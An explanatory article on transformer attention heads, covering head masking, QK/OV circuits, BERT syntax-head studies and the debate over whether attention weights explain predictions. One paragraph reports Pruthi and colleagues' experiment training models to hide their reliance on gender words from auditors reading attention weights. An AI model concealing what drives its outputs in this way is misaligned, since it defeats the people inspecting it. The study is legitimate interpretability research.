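# Attention heads in transformer language models: what they do, and how masking finds the ones a model needs

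## What is an attention head, and what does it mean to mask one?

An attention head is one of several small units that run in parallel inside each layer of a transformer, the type of neural network behind most large language models. Heads move information from one word to another, while the rest of the layer works on each word separately. For example, in the sentence "the cup broke because it fell", a head can carry information about "cup" to the position of "it". Masking a head means multiplying its output by zero while the model runs. Researchers then check what the model gets wrong without that head, to find the heads it needs for a given task. They also study attention weights, the numbers that record how much a head draws on each word, for hints about what the heads do.

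*Attention Is All You Need* (Vaswani, Shazeer and colleagues, 2017) introduced the transformer as a translation system with eight heads in each attention layer. Earlier translation networks already used attention, but as an addition to recurrent components, which processed a sentence one position after another. Vaswani and colleagues used several heads so that each could read different positions for different kinds of information, instead of having a single head average over everything it reads. From some examples, they concluded that individual heads had clearly learned different tasks, many of them apparently related to sentence structure. Much of the later research on heads in effect tests that claim.

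### From text to a prediction

A language model splits its input into tokens, which are words, fragments of words or punctuation marks from a fixed vocabulary. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) gives the example of "Ralph", which is one token after a space but two, "R" and "alph", without one. An embedding table then converts each token into a vector, which is a list of numbers. The list has 512 numbers in the original transformer and as many as tens of thousands in large models. Information about word order enters separately, either through these vectors or inside the attention computation.

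The vectors pass through a stack of layers, of which GPT-3 has 96. Each layer has an attention block, made up of heads, and a feed-forward block, which transforms the vector at each position separately. Each block adds a new vector to the one it receives, and the running total at each position is called the residual stream. Elhage and colleagues at the AI company Anthropic describe the residual stream as a communication channel. It does no processing itself, but every layer reads from it what earlier layers have added. *Mechanistic Interpretability for Neural Networks* (2026) still explains transformers this way, describing the residual stream as the model's "information highway".

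At the end of the stack, an unembedding matrix converts the vector at the last position into logits, which are raw scores for each token in the vocabulary. The softmax function turns these into probabilities by exponentiating each score and dividing by the sum of the exponentials. Because the final vector is a sum and matrix multiplication distributes over addition, the logits are also a sum. In *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models*, Ferrando, Sarti and colleagues (2024) write this sum with one term for each head, one for each feed-forward block and one for the original embedding, so it makes sense to ask what a single head contributes to a prediction.

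Layer normalisation, a rescaling step that stabilises training, complicates this slightly. The original transformer applied it after each addition. Modern models apply it to the copy that each block reads, which leaves the running total unchanged. Either way, the scaling factor depends on the whole vector, so removing one head also changes the scale of everything else. Elhage and colleagues fold the fixed parts of the operation into the neighbouring matrices and treat the remainder as a variable weight on each path through the model.

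### One head, step by step

A head has four learned matrices, $W_Q$, $W_K$, $W_V$ and $W_O$. Let $x_i$ be the residual stream at position $i$ when the layer reads it. The head computes its output for that position as follows.

1. It multiplies $x_i$ by $W_Q$ to get a query, $q_i$. It multiplies the vector $x_j$ at every position $j$ that it may read by $W_K$ to get a key, $k_j$. Queries and keys are short vectors, often of 64 or 128 numbers.
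2. It takes the dot product of the query with each key (multiply matching entries, then add up) and divides by $\sqrt{d_h}$, where $d_h$ is the length of these short vectors. This gives one score for each position.
3. A softmax over the scores gives the attention weights $a_{ij}$, which lie between 0 and 1 and sum to 1.
4. It multiplies each $x_j$ by $W_V$ to get a value, $v_j$, adds up the values in proportion to their weights, and multiplies the result by $W_O$, which brings it back to the full width of the residual stream.

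In symbols:

$$a_{ij}=\frac{\exp\left(q_i\cdot k_j/\sqrt{d_h}\right)}{\sum_m \exp\left(q_i\cdot k_m/\sqrt{d_h}\right)},\qquad \mathrm{head}(i)=\Big(\sum_j a_{ij}\,v_j\Big)W_O$$

Vaswani and colleagues wrote the head's computation for all positions at once, excluding the output projection, as $\mathrm{softmax}(QK^{\top}/\sqrt{d_k})V$. The head's attention pattern is the full table of weights $a_{ij}$ for a text, with one row for each reading position.

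Dividing by $\sqrt{d_h}$ keeps the scores from getting too large. If the entries of a query and a key are independent, with mean 0 and variance 1, their dot product has variance $d_h$, so with 64 entries an undivided score of 8 or −8 is not unusual. Vaswani and colleagues suspected that scores of that size push the softmax into a region where its gradients are almost zero, and a model learns very little from gradients that small.

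### A sum over heads, with a switch on each term

Vaswani and colleagues described the last step differently. In their version the layer lines up the weighted value sums of all its heads end to end and multiplies the resulting long vector by one large output matrix. Elhage and colleagues point out that this is the same calculation. Slice the large matrix into blocks, one for each head, and the product falls apart into separate terms:

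$$\mathrm{Attn}(i)=\sum_{h=1}^{N_h}\mathrm{head}_h(i)$$

Here $N_h$ is the number of heads in the layer. Programmers prefer the single big multiplication because it runs faster. The sum is more useful for understanding heads, since no head's term depends on any other head in the same layer.

Michel, Levy and Neubig (2019), in *Are Sixteen Heads Really Better than One?*, turned the sum into an experiment by putting a mask variable $\xi_h$ (the Greek letter xi) in front of each term:

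$$\mathrm{Attn}(i)=\sum_{h=1}^{N_h}\xi_h\,\mathrm{head}_h(i),\qquad \xi_h\in\{0,1\}$$

When every $\xi_h$ is 1, the model is unchanged. Setting $\xi_3$ to 0 removes the third head's term at every position and leaves the other terms in that layer as they were. The mask can multiply either the weighted sum of values or the vector that comes out of $W_O$. The result is the same because a vector can be scaled before or after a matrix multiplication.

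A masked head still computes its queries, keys and weights, so its attention pattern is unchanged, but the model discards its output. Other heads in the same layer still receive the same input. Later layers receive a residual stream that lacks the masked head's output, so their own attention patterns and outputs can change. The difference in the model's final answer therefore combines the loss of the head with these later changes.

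### Where a head reads and what it writes

Elhage and colleagues rearranged the formula again to combine the head's four matrices into two larger ones. The scores depend on $W_Q$ and $W_K$ only through their product, $W_Q W_K^{\top}$, which determines which positions the head reads. The output depends on the other two matrices only through $W_V W_O$, which determines what the head adds to the residual stream from those positions. Interpretability researchers usually call these two products the QK (query-key) circuit and the OV (output-value) circuit, though "circuit" more often means a larger set of components that together produce some behaviour.

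In a one-layer model, the two parts can in principle be read directly. *Emergence of Minimal Circuits for Indirect Object Identification in Attention-Only Transformers* (2025) multiplies the embedding and unembedding matrices into them, as Elhage and colleagues had done. The query-key part then becomes a table with a score for each pair of a reading token and a token read. The value-output part becomes a table showing how each token read changes every logit. With a vocabulary of about 50,000 tokens, each table has about 2.5 billion entries, too many for anyone to read in full.

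Elhage and colleagues defend treating the two parts as independent with a thought experiment. They imagine running a model once to record all its attention patterns, then running it again with those patterns frozen. If the model has only attention layers, and normalisation is ignored, the logits in the second run are a linear function of the tokens, so all the nonlinear behaviour comes from computing where to read.

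The division also explains some odd errors. Suppose a head raises the probability of "mind" after "keep … in" and of "bay" after "keep … at". It can do this by reading "keep" from both "in" and "at" and writing a vector that favours both "mind" and "bay". But then it must also raise the probability of "keep … in bay" and "keep … at mind", because the vector depends on "keep" and not on whether the head is reading from "in" or "at". Elhage and colleagues often found such errors in their one-layer models.

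The query-key part alone determines a head's attention pattern. The pattern can show that a head at "in" gave "keep" a weight of 0.7, but not whether the head then wrote a vector that favours "mind", counts against it, or is too short to matter. That depends on $W_V$ and $W_O$, which don't affect the head's own pattern.

### An example with three tokens and two heads

As an example, a toy model with one layer, two heads, no feed-forward block and no normalisation is given the text "the cat sat" and predicts the next token. Its residual stream has two numbers at each position. Each query, key and value is a single number, so $\sqrt{d_h}$ is 1. The embeddings are (1, 0) for "the", (0, 1) for "cat" and (1, 1) for "sat". The query at "sat" is 1 in both heads, so each attention score equals the corresponding key.

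| Reading from "sat" | the | cat | sat |
|---|---|---|---|
| Head A, score | 1.39 | −1.61 | −0.22 |
| Head A, exponential of score | 4.0 | 0.2 | 0.8 |
| Head A, attention weight | 0.80 | 0.04 | 0.16 |
| Head A, value | 5 | 1 | 6 |
| Head B, score | 0 | 0.69 | 0.69 |
| Head B, exponential of score | 1 | 2 | 2 |
| Head B, attention weight | 0.20 | 0.40 | 0.40 |
| Head B, value | 2 | 1 | 3 |

Head A's exponentials add up to 5, so "the" gets a weight of 4/5, or 0.80. The weighted sum of its values is 0.80 × 5 + 0.04 × 1 + 0.16 × 6 = 5. With an output matrix of (0.2, 0.4), the head writes (1, 2). Head B's weighted sum is 0.20 × 2 + 0.40 × 1 + 0.40 × 3 = 2, and with an output matrix of (1, −0.5) it writes (2, −1).

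The attention output is (1, 2) + (2, −1) = (3, 1). Adding the embedding of "sat" gives (4, 2). In this example, the first number is the logit of "down" and the second is the logit of "up", the only two candidates. The logit difference is 2 in favor of "down", which the softmax turns into a probability of 88% for that word.

Masking head B changes the sum to 1 × (1, 2) + 0 × (2, −1) = (1, 2). The residual stream becomes (2, 3), and the probability of "down" falls to 27%, which flips the prediction. Masking head A instead makes the residual stream (3, 0), and "down" becomes more likely than it was with both heads active.

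Attention weights alone don't show how a head affects the prediction. Someone who saw only the weights would probably have picked head A as the important one, because it concentrates on a single token while head B spreads its weight out. Reversing the signs in head B's output matrix, to (−1, 0.5), leaves every score and weight in the table the same, but the head now writes (−2, 1) and the model predicts "up" by 4 to 0.

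### Masking, ablation, pruning and the other masks

Ablation means replacing a component's output during a run to see what changes. Setting a head's mask to 0 replaces its output with zeros; other experiments substitute the head's average output, or its output on a different text. Pruning permanently removes the head's matrices from the model. Without further training, a pruned model makes the same predictions as one with the same heads masked, but it needs less computation. When Michel and colleagues pruned half the heads of BERT, a language model that Google researchers released in 2018, it processed 17.5% more examples per second in batches of 16 or 64, but only 1.9% more with one example at a time.

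The word "mask" has two other meanings in work on transformers. A causal mask stops a model that generates text from reading ahead. It sets the scores of all later positions to minus infinity before the softmax, which gives them a weight of exactly zero. The causal mask is part of the model's normal operation and acts on individual entries of every head's attention pattern, whereas a head mask is applied by an experimenter and acts on the whole output of one head. In BERT's training task, "masked language modelling", the model guesses tokens that the trainers have hidden in a text, which has nothing to do with switching off heads.

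### Heads in different kinds of model

BERT is an encoder, meaning it turns text into vectors for uses such as classification. Its heads attend to tokens both before and after the current one. The base version has 12 layers of 12 heads, or 144 in all. Generative models such as the GPT series are decoders and have a causal mask in every layer.

Translation models in the original design have an encoder for the source sentence and a decoder for the translation, with three types of attention heads. Encoder heads attend to the source, and decoder self-attention heads attend to the translation produced so far. Encoder-decoder heads take their queries from the decoder and their keys and values from the encoder's output, so each position in the translation can draw on any part of the source. The translation model that Michel and colleagues masked has six layers with 16 heads of each type per layer,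 for a total of 288. The same mask equation applies to all three types, but a finding about one type may not hold for another.

Most current large language models use a variant called grouped-query attention, as *HydraHead* (2026) notes. Ainslie, Lee-Thorp and colleagues proposed it in *GQA* (2023) to speed up generation. A generative model stores the keys and values of all earlier tokens and has to load them again for every token it produces, which is a severe bottleneck. An earlier remedy, multi-query attention, let all heads in a layer share a single set of keys and values. This was fast but could lower quality and make training unstable. As a compromise, grouped-query attention divides the query heads into groups, and each group shares one key head and one value head. It is the same as multi-query attention if the layer has only one group, and the same as standard attention if every head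 has its own group.

Ainslie and colleagues tested the idea on T5 XXL, a large encoder-decoder model. They averaged the key and value matrices within each group, then trained the model for another 5% of the original amount. They left the encoder's self-attention unchanged because an encoder handles all positions at once, so the bottleneck does not slow it much. With eight groups, the model took 0.28 seconds per sample and averaged 47.1 over seven datasets, compared with 1.51 seconds and 47.2 for the original. The multi-query version took 0.24 seconds and scored 46.6.

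Query heads can still be masked individually when they share keys and values. Suppose a layer has 32 query heads and eight key-value heads, so that four query heads share each set of keys and values. Each of the four still has its own query matrix and its own slice of the output matrix, so it can read different positions and write different vectors. *TransMLA* (2025) writes the layer's output as a sum over all query heads, as in the older design, so an experimenter can switch off one query head and leave the other three running. Zeroing a shared value head would disable all four. Pruning, however, is less useful than it was in the older design, because the keys and values have to stay as long as any query head in the group still needs them.

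## What do attention patterns show about the relations between words?

BERT produces 144 attention patterns for every sentence, one for each head. In some of them, verbs appear to attend to their objects, and pronouns appear to attend to the nouns they stand for. A few such examples prove little, because with so many heads and word pairs, some will match grammar by chance. In 2019, several groups therefore began to measure how well BERT's heads matched grammar across whole collections of text.

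### Scoring a pattern against a parse

Researchers usually compare attention patterns with a dependency parse, made by linguists or software. The parse attaches every word except one, normally the main verb, to a parent word and labels the relation. In "The dog chased a small cat", "small" attaches to "cat" as a modifier and "cat" attaches to "chased" as its object. Linguists call the parent word the "head", a term unrelated to attention heads.

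To score an attention head, a researcher takes each word, finds the other word that gets the largest weight from it, and checks whether the parse links the two. The head's score for a relation is the share of cases it gets right. Only the ranking counts, so a weight of 0.3 is as good as 0.9 if it is the largest in its row. Here is the test applied to two invented heads:

| Word | Parent | Relation | Distance to parent | Head X reads mostly | Head Y reads mostly |
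|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The | dog | determiner | +1 | dog ✓ | dog ✓ |
| dog | chased | subject | +1 | chased ✓ | cat ✗ |
| a | cat | determiner | +2 | small ✗ | cat ✓ |
| small | cat | modifier | +1 | cat ✓ | cat ✓ |
| cat | chased | object | −3 | full stop ✗ | dog ✗ |

Both heads get three of the five relations right, but head X always attends to the next word. A head can score 60% here without any sensitivity to grammar because many English words come directly before their parents.

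A positional baseline identifies such heads. For each relation, the researcher finds the most common distance between a word and its parent, then guesses that distance every time. For English determiners it is +1, the next word. In the example, this rule correctly picks "dog" for "The" but wrongly picks "small" for "a", getting one of the two right. Head X does no better, but Head Y gets both right. Its match of "a" with "cat", which skips the adjective, is the only result in the table that position can't explain.

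### The best heads in BERT

In *What Does BERT Look At?*, Clark, Khandelwal and colleagues (2019) ran this test on the base version of BERT, using *Wall Street Journal* articles with dependency annotations. BERT splits about 8% of the words in these articles into several tokens. To get attention weights between whole words, the researchers added up the weights going to the parts of a split word and averaged the weights coming from them. They scored each head in both directions, from word to parent and from parent to word. The table gives the accuracy of the best head for some of the relations.

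| Relation | Best head (%) | Positional baseline (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Verb particle ("gave **up**") | 99.1 | 91.4 |
| Determiner ("**the** market") | 94.3 | 51.7 |
| Direct object ("sold **shares**") | 86.8 | 40.0 |
| Passive auxiliary ("**was** sold") | 82.5 | 40.5 |
| Possessive ("**its** profits") | 80.5 | 47.7 |
| Object of a preposition ("in **March**") | 76.3 | 34.6 |
| Noun modifying a noun ("**stock** market") | 70.4 | 70.2 |
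| Subject ("**prices** fell") | 58.5 | 45.5 |
| All relations together | 34.5 | 26.3 |

The highest score in the table, for particles, is among the least informative, because particles nearly always follow their verb directly and the baseline gets 91.4% of them right. The match for nouns that modify nouns is almost no evidence, since the best of 144 heads scores 70.4% and guessing the next word scores 70.2%. Direct objects are much better evidence because their distance from the verb varies, and one head in the eighth layer finds the verb more than twice as often as the baseline does.

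Clark and colleagues also tested coreference, where two expressions refer to the same thing, often many words apart. They measured how often the main word of a mention gave its largest weight to the main word of an earlier mention of the same thing. In one head in the fifth layer, it did this 65% of the time. Choosing the nearest mention was correct 27% of the time, and choosing the nearest one with the same main word was correct 52% of the time. A simple rule-based system that also checked number, gender and person reached 69%.

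The last row of the grammar table shows that no single head comes close to parsing a sentence. In *Do Attention Heads in BERT Track Syntactic Dependencies?*, Htut, Phang and colleagues (2019) tested this further on the large version of BERT, which has 384 heads, and on RoBERTa, a model of the same design trained for longer and on more data. They used a different set of parsed English sentences and ignored the direction of each link. They too found heads that specialised in particular relations. The best BERT head for objects scored 86.4% against a baseline of 40.5%, while the same architecture with random weights reached only 12.9%, so the match must come from training. For adjectives, the margin over the baseline was small, 84.0% against 78.7%.

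Htut and colleagues then looked for a generalist, a head whose pattern contains the whole parse. For every head they computed the maximum spanning tree, which is the set of links that joins all the words into one tree with the largest total weight. They compared these trees with a baseline that links each word to its neighbour. The trees from BERT's heads were only slightly better than the baseline, even though the algorithm had been given the correct root word to start from and the baseline had not.

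Clark and colleagues got much better results by combining heads. They trained a small parser that assigns one weight to each head in each direction and adds up the weighted attention between every pair of words. It found the correct parent for 61% of words, or 77% when the weights could also depend on word vectors from another system. A network with the word vectors and the distances between words, but no attention, reached 58%. BERT's attention patterns therefore contain a good deal of information about English grammar, spread over many heads that each match one or two relations.

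### Separator tokens and recurring shapes

Most of the attention weight in BERT has no obvious connection with grammar. BERT's input has a separator token after each passage of text. Clark and colleagues ran the model on 1,000 extracts from Wikipedia. Most were 128 tokens long and had two separators, so heads that spread their weight evenly would give the separators about 1/64 of it. In layers 6 to 10, the separators got more than half.

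Clark and colleagues suggested that a head attends to the separator when its function does not apply to the current word. In the head that links objects to verbs, for example, words other than nouns mostly gave their weight to the separator. The separators do not seem to collect a summary of the passage for other heads to use, because at a separator's position, heads gave over 90% of their weight to the separators rather than spreading it over the whole passage. Clark and colleagues also calculated that, from BERT's fifth layer upwards, small changes in the weight on separators would hardly affect the training error. Generative models show a similar concentration of attention on the first token, which researchers now call an attention sink.

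Other heads attend to tokens based on their position. Clark and colleagues found four that put more than half their weight on the previous token and five that put more than half on the next one. They noted that Elena Voita and colleagues had meanwhile found positional heads in translation models, along with syntactic heads and heads that attend to rare words.

In *Revealing the Dark Secrets of BERT*, Kovaleva, Romanov and colleagues (2019) sorted attention patterns into five types by their shape when drawn as a grid. A pattern shows vertical stripes if every word attends to the same special token, and a diagonal if every word attends to its neighbour. A third type combines the two, and a fourth forms blocks, where the words of one sentence attend only to that sentence. The fifth is a mixed group that changes with the input, which they thought most likely to reflect language structure. They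 labelled about 400 patterns by hand and trained an image classifier to sort the rest. Between 32% and 61% of patterns fell into the mixed group, depending on the task for which they had further trained BERT. They treated these figures as an upper limit on the share of heads that could capture structure beyond neighbours and separators.

In a search for heads that link verbs to subjects or pronouns to nouns, the candidates had diagonal attention patterns. English usually puts these words close together, so the search couldn't distinguish a grammatical head from one that attends to the neighbouring token.

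### What a match leaves open

If a head clearly beats the positional baseline, the relation can be read off its attention weights. For example, someone with only the attention pattern of a head that tracks direct objects could find most of the direct objects in a newspaper article. BERT learned this pattern from texts that had no grammatical labels.

The attention pattern doesn't show whether BERT uses the relation, because it doesn't show what the head outputs, and other heads may supply the same information. Clark and colleagues acknowledged this, but they wanted to know what the model had learned, and they considered a syntactic head an important finding even if the model did not always use it in later tasks.

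Kovaleva and colleagues tested whether BERT uses heads that link related words. They took 473 short sentences in which annotators had marked the participants in a situation, such as "he" as the person feeling the emotion in "He was becoming agitated". Two of BERT's heads stood out for linking such words. Disabling each one, by making it read all tokens equally, did not lower accuracy on any of seven language-understanding tasks. But these tasks could easily have missed a moderately useful head, because on two of them, disabling a head at random raised accuracy on average.

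Researchers were slow to follow up with interventions. In *The Grammar of Transformers*, Graichen, de-Dios-Flores and Boleda (2026) reviewed 337 articles about syntax in transformer language models and found that only 19% used interventions. BERT and its variants accounted for 58% of the results. The 2019 scores come from encoders that read in both directions, so they may not apply to today's generative models.

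### Flattening the matching heads in generative models

In *Revealing Redundant Syntax in Large Language Models through Multi-Hop Dependency Paths*, Sashida, Kojima and colleagues (2026) combined dependency scores with an intervention in three generative models: GPT-2 XL, Llama 3 8B and Qwen3-8B. They scored heads on two kinds of path between words. A dependency path (DP) is a single link in the parse. In "He sat on the chair", one DP joins "sat" to "chair" and another joins "chair" to "on". A multi-hop dependency path (MDP) is a chain of two or three such links, and they treat its two ends as a pair. The chain from "sat" through "chair" to "on" gives the pair "sat" and "on".

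MDPs suit a model that can't read ahead, because at "on" it can read "sat" but not "chair". The best head in GPT-2 XL matched 71.1% of pairs like "sat" and "on", compared with 40.5% of pairs like "sat" and "chair". Some of that gap comes from position, as almost half of the pairs like "sat" and "on" are adjacent. With adjacent pairs excluded, the scores were 56.6% and 40.7%. A head then gets no credit for reading the previous token, though one that always reads two tokens back could still benefit.

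For the intervention, Sashida and colleagues selected the 10% of heads with the highest scores on "sat … chair" links (the DP selection, 120 heads in GPT-2 XL), the top 10% on "sat on" links (the MDP selection), and the two combined. They then spread each selected head's attention evenly over the tokens it could read after the first. The first token kept its original weight, so that the results would not depend on disturbing the attention sink. If a head gave the first token a weight of 0.6 and could read four others, each of those now got 0.1. A head flattened in this way still writes a vector, unlike a masked head, but it can no longer weight some of the later tokens more than others.

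They measured the damage on two benchmarks. BLiMP consists of pairs of sentences that differ in one grammatical detail, such as "Many girls insulted themselves" and "Many girls insulted herself", and a model passes if it gives the correct one a higher probability. LAMBADA asks for a missing word that depends on the wider context of a passage. In GPT-2 XL, accuracy fell as follows:

| Flattened heads | Fall on BLiMP (percentage points) | Fall on LAMBADA (percentage points) |
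|---|---|---|
| DP selection | 1.35 | 4.70 |
| MDP selection | 4.81 | 25.17 |
| Both combined | 7.11 | 32.99 |

As a control, Sashida and colleagues flattened equal numbers of randomly chosen heads. Flattening the selected heads caused a larger fall in all six cases, though the paper plots the control results without giving exact values. The combined selection contains more heads than either of the others, which probably explains part of its larger effect. The advantage over random heads was weaker for Llama 3 8B on LAMBADA, and it disappeared in all three models when the researchers selected heads by parataxis, the loose link between clauses in a sentence like "Just go here, it's simply amazing".

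In most cases, heads that match grammar matter more than heads picked at random, but it is less clear that they matter because of the grammar. Flattening a head disrupts its whole attention pattern, and flattening these heads also greatly lowered scores on LAMBADA, which isn't a grammar test. The two columns are not on the same scale, since guessing gets half of BLiMP right, but a loss of 25 points on LAMBADA suggests that many of the selected heads also carry other information from the context.

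### Pointing heads at the wrong noun

A narrower intervention is to make a head attend to the wrong word and check whether the model's predictions change to match. Timkey and Linzen (2026), in *Do Syntax Heads Influence Model Behavior?*, did this with four heads in GPT-2 small that earlier researchers had found to link verbs to their subjects. In a sentence beginning "The flower by the bed is", the subject is "flower", so "blooming" is a sensible next word and "made", which would suit "bed", is not. Timkey and Linzen forced all four heads to attend only to "bed" from the position of "is". If the model relies on these heads to find the subject, it should now give "made" a higher probability than "blooming".

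A preference score of 1 means that the model chooses between the two words as it would after "The flower is", and a score of 0 means that it chooses as it would after "The bed is". The average score across the sentences was 0.94 before the intervention and 0.72 after it. The heads had some influence, but the model still mostly treated the flower as the subject.

Timkey and Linzen also compared these four subject heads with random sets of four other heads, resampling the sentences and the random sets 100,000 times. They would credit the subject heads with a special role if random heads had the larger effect in fewer than 5% of the samples. Random heads had the larger effect in 12.3% of samples for the chosen word pairs and 3.5% for a second measure, based on the probabilities of all possible next words, so only the second measure met the threshold. Neither result is strong, because the test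 used only 48 sentences of a single type and one small model.

They offer two explanations for the weak effect. Information about the subject may reach the prediction by other routes, or the heads may have mattered more earlier in training. Chen, Shwartz-Ziv and colleagues (2023), in *Sudden Drops in the Loss*, had already found evidence in BERT that fits the second explanation. They trained several copies of the model from scratch and tracked how well its attention patterns matched dependency parses. The match rose abruptly after roughly 20,000 training steps, and BLiMP scores began to climb shortly afterwards. Other copies, trained with a penalty for attention between grammatically linked words, never developed the same grammatical ability. The penalty may have impaired more than grammar, though, because linked words are often the best clues to a hidden word.

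When Chen and colleagues applied the penalty for only the first 3,000 steps, the model performed better than one trained normally, although the advantage faded with longer training. They think that grammatical attention is a simple strategy that BERT picks up early, at the expense of other useful strategies.

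## Does a high attention weight mean that a token mattered?

Grammar scores show what someone can read off a head's attention weights. Many researchers have also wanted to use the weights to explain why a model gave a particular answer. In 2019, several papers disagreed about whether this is sound, for example whether "waste" is the reason a model classified a film review as negative if its largest weight falls on that word.

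Most of these studies tested an older kind of model than the transformer. In these models, an encoder, usually a recurrent network that runs over the words in both directions, produces a vector for each word that can contain information from any other word. A single attention layer then gives each vector a weight, adds up the weighted vectors, and passes the sum to a final layer that picks an answer. Each text has a single list of weights, whereas a transformer has a table of weights for every head.

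### Two tests that attention weights failed

Jain and Wallace (2019), in *Attention is not Explanation*, asked whether attention weights faithfully explain a model's prediction, meaning that they show why the model made it. If they do, the weights should agree with other measures of a word's importance, and very different weights should produce a different prediction.

They compared attention with two other measures. A word's gradient shows how strongly the output responds to a small change in that word's input. Leave-one-out deletes the word and measures how much the output changes. They used Kendall's τ (tau) to test whether attention ranked the words of a text in a similar order to these measures. τ is the share of word pairs that two rankings put in the same order minus the share they put in opposite orders. A τ of 1 means the rankings are identical, and 0 means they are unrelated. At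 0.4, the rankings agree on the order of 70% of word pairs.

The table gives the average τ for four of their tasks. Where there are two numbers, they are for the two possible answers.

| Task | Recurrent encoder, gradient | Recurrent encoder, leave-one-out | Word-by-word encoder, gradient |
|---|---|---|---|
| Film reviews, positive or negative | 0.37, 0.37 | 0.30, 0.31 | 0.65, 0.66 |
| Posts on hockey or baseball | 0.08, 0.13 | 0.05, 0.14 | 0.65, 0.66 |
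| Hospital records, diabetes or not | 0.47, 0.38 | 0.44, 0.38 | 0.68, 0.68 |
| Questions about CNN articles | 0.20 | 0.16 | 0.48 |

The last column is for a simpler encoder that processes each word separately, and its attention weights agree with the gradients much better. Jain and Wallace therefore suspect that the recurrent encoder causes the weaker agreement. Its attention weights apply to vectors that all the words may have influenced, but people see the weights displayed over the original words. Jain and Wallace concede that nobody knows how high τ ought to be, and that unimportant words may add noise to it. The same noise should have lowered the agreement between gradients and leave-one-out, but those two measures agreed considerably better with each other than either did with attention.

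For the other test, Jain and Wallace changed the attention weights and left the rest of the model alone. In one negative review, the model gave a lot of weight to "waste" and produced an output of 0.01, where 0 means negative. They constructed another list of weights that emphasised "was" and also produced 0.01. Shuffling the original weights at random typically moved the output by only 0.006.

They looked for such alternatives systematically by solving an optimisation problem for each text. In its simplest form, with $\alpha$ for the original weights, $\tilde\alpha$ for the alternative and $\hat y$ for the model's output, it is:

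$$\max_{\tilde\alpha}\ \mathrm{JSD}(\tilde\alpha,\alpha)\quad\text{subject to}\quad \mathrm{TVD}\big(\hat y(\tilde\alpha),\hat y(\alpha)\big)\le\epsilon$$

JSD, the Jensen-Shannon divergence, measures how different two lists of weights are, from 0 for identical lists to about 0.69 for lists with no overlap. TVD, the total variation distance, is half the sum of the absolute differences between two sets of output probabilities. The limit $\epsilon$ was 0.01 for classification and 0.05 for question answering. For many texts, the search found weights whose JSD from the original weights was near the maximum. The main exception was records that the model classified as showing diabetes, where a few words are enough to identify the answer and moving attention off them changed the output.

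For example, suppose the encoder produces the same vector, one that favours "negative", at every position. The attention weights sum to 1, so the weighted sum is that same vector, whatever the weights are.

In *Is Attention Interpretable?*, Serrano and Smith (2019) used a less demanding test. They asked only whether the weights correctly rank the vectors entering the attention layer, rather than the original words, by their importance to the decision. Some of their classifiers attended over all the words of a text. Others, called hierarchical, attended over the words of each sentence and then over the sentences. Some of the texts were reviews, and others were questions from Yahoo Answers.

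Researchers removed a vector by setting its attention weight to zero and scaling up the other weights until they summed to 1 again. In hierarchical models with a recurrent encoder, removing the sentence vector with the largest weight usually changed the output more than removing a random one. In 8% to 12% of texts, depending on the dataset, removing the top-weighted sentence changed the predicted class and removing the random one did not. The reverse happened in under 3% of texts. In 84% to 90%, neither removal changed the class.

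Next, they removed vectors one at a time, starting from the top of a ranking, until the model's predicted class changed. A good ranking should require few removals. Ranking by attention often required fewer than a random order, but ranking by gradients did better. In every model with an encoder, the texts where gradients required fewer removals than attention outnumbered the texts where attention required fewer by at least 1.6 to 1.

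The encoder made a large difference here too. With a recurrent encoder over whole texts, Serrano and Smith often had to remove a large share of the words before the class changed. They needed fewer removals with an encoder that mixes only neighbouring words, and far fewer with no encoder. Without an encoder, attention did about as well as the gradients or better. Attention weights can thus be a decent guide to importance when little mixing has come before them. A transformer mixes information between positions in every layer, so this result suggests that its attention weights may be a poorer guide, although Serrano and Smith did not test multi-head attention or self-attention.

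### The reply, and weights trained to mislead

Wiegreffe and Pinter (2019), in *Attention is not not Explanation*, defended attention as explanation, also using recurrent models. They objected that Jain and Wallace had detached the attention weights from the network that computes them. A trained network computes these weights from the text, using parameters learned together with the rest, but the search for alternatives could choose any list of numbers, including ones the network would never produce. Jain and Wallace had acknowledged this possibility.

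Wiegreffe and Pinter also disputed Jain and Wallace's definition of an explanation. Treating an alternative set of weights as evidence against the original set, as Jain and Wallace did, assumes that a prediction has only one valid explanation. Wiegreffe and Pinter argued that attention can be one explanation among several, and that whether it counts as one depends on how "explanation" is defined.

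Wiegreffe and Pinter proposed four tests. The first replaces the learned attention weights with equal ones. If the model solves a task just as well that way, the task can't reveal much about attention. The second measures how much the weights vary between training runs that differ only in their random seed. The third trains a whole model to imitate the original's predictions with different attention weights, so that the alternative weights come from a working network. The fourth puts a trained model's attention weights, unchanged, into a simpler network that processes each word separately. Wiegreffe and Pinter could sometimes train models with very different attention weights and similar predictions, but the simpler network performed poorly with those weights. They concluded that the earlier work had not shown attention to be useless for explanation.

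Their objection is strong against the constructed weights, but it doesn't undermine the finding that attention weights correlate poorly with gradients and leave-one-out scores. It also applies less to Serrano and Smith, who tested whether a decision depends on the vectors with the largest weights and did not offer rival explanations. The decision usually stayed the same when they removed the vector with the largest weight.

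Pruthi and colleagues (2019), in *Learning to Deceive with Attention-Based Explanations*, gave the defenders a harder case by training networks that really do compute misleading weights. They penalised the models for attending to chosen words, such as those that reveal a person's gender. The models, which included recurrent classifiers and BERT, learned to give these words very little weight while still relying on them. An auditor who looked only at the weights could wrongly conclude that gender had played no part. The experiment shows that a low weight can't prove that a model ignored a word, though it doesn't show that misleading weights are common, because ordinary training has no such penalty.

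Kadem and Zheng (2026) review the dispute in *Interpreting Transformers Through Attention Head Intervention* and separate plausible explanations, which make sense to people, from faithful ones, which match what the model does. They think attention patterns are useful for forming hypotheses that ablation must then test. *Attention Meets Post-hoc Interpretability* (2024) points out that both sides in 2019 relied mainly on experiments. Arithmetic can answer part of the question for a transformer head.

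### Many sets of weights, one output

Suppose a head attends to three tokens whose values are the single numbers 1, 3 and 2. With weights of 0.4, 0.4 and 0.2, the weighted sum is 0.4 + 1.2 + 0.4 = 2. The sum is also 2 with weights of 0.5, 0.5 and 0, or with weights of 0, 0 and 1. The head's output is therefore the same whether the third token gets all of the weight or none of it.

Real values have more than one number, but in a long text the weights can still change without changing the head's output. If a head reads $n$ tokens and its values have $d_h$ numbers each, keeping the output fixed imposes at most $d_h$ conditions on the weights, and the requirement that they sum to 1 adds another. That leaves at least $n-d_h-1$ independent ways to change the weights, which is 871 for 1,000 tokens and values of 128 numbers. Softmax weights are never exactly zero, so a small enough change in any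 of these directions still gives valid weights.

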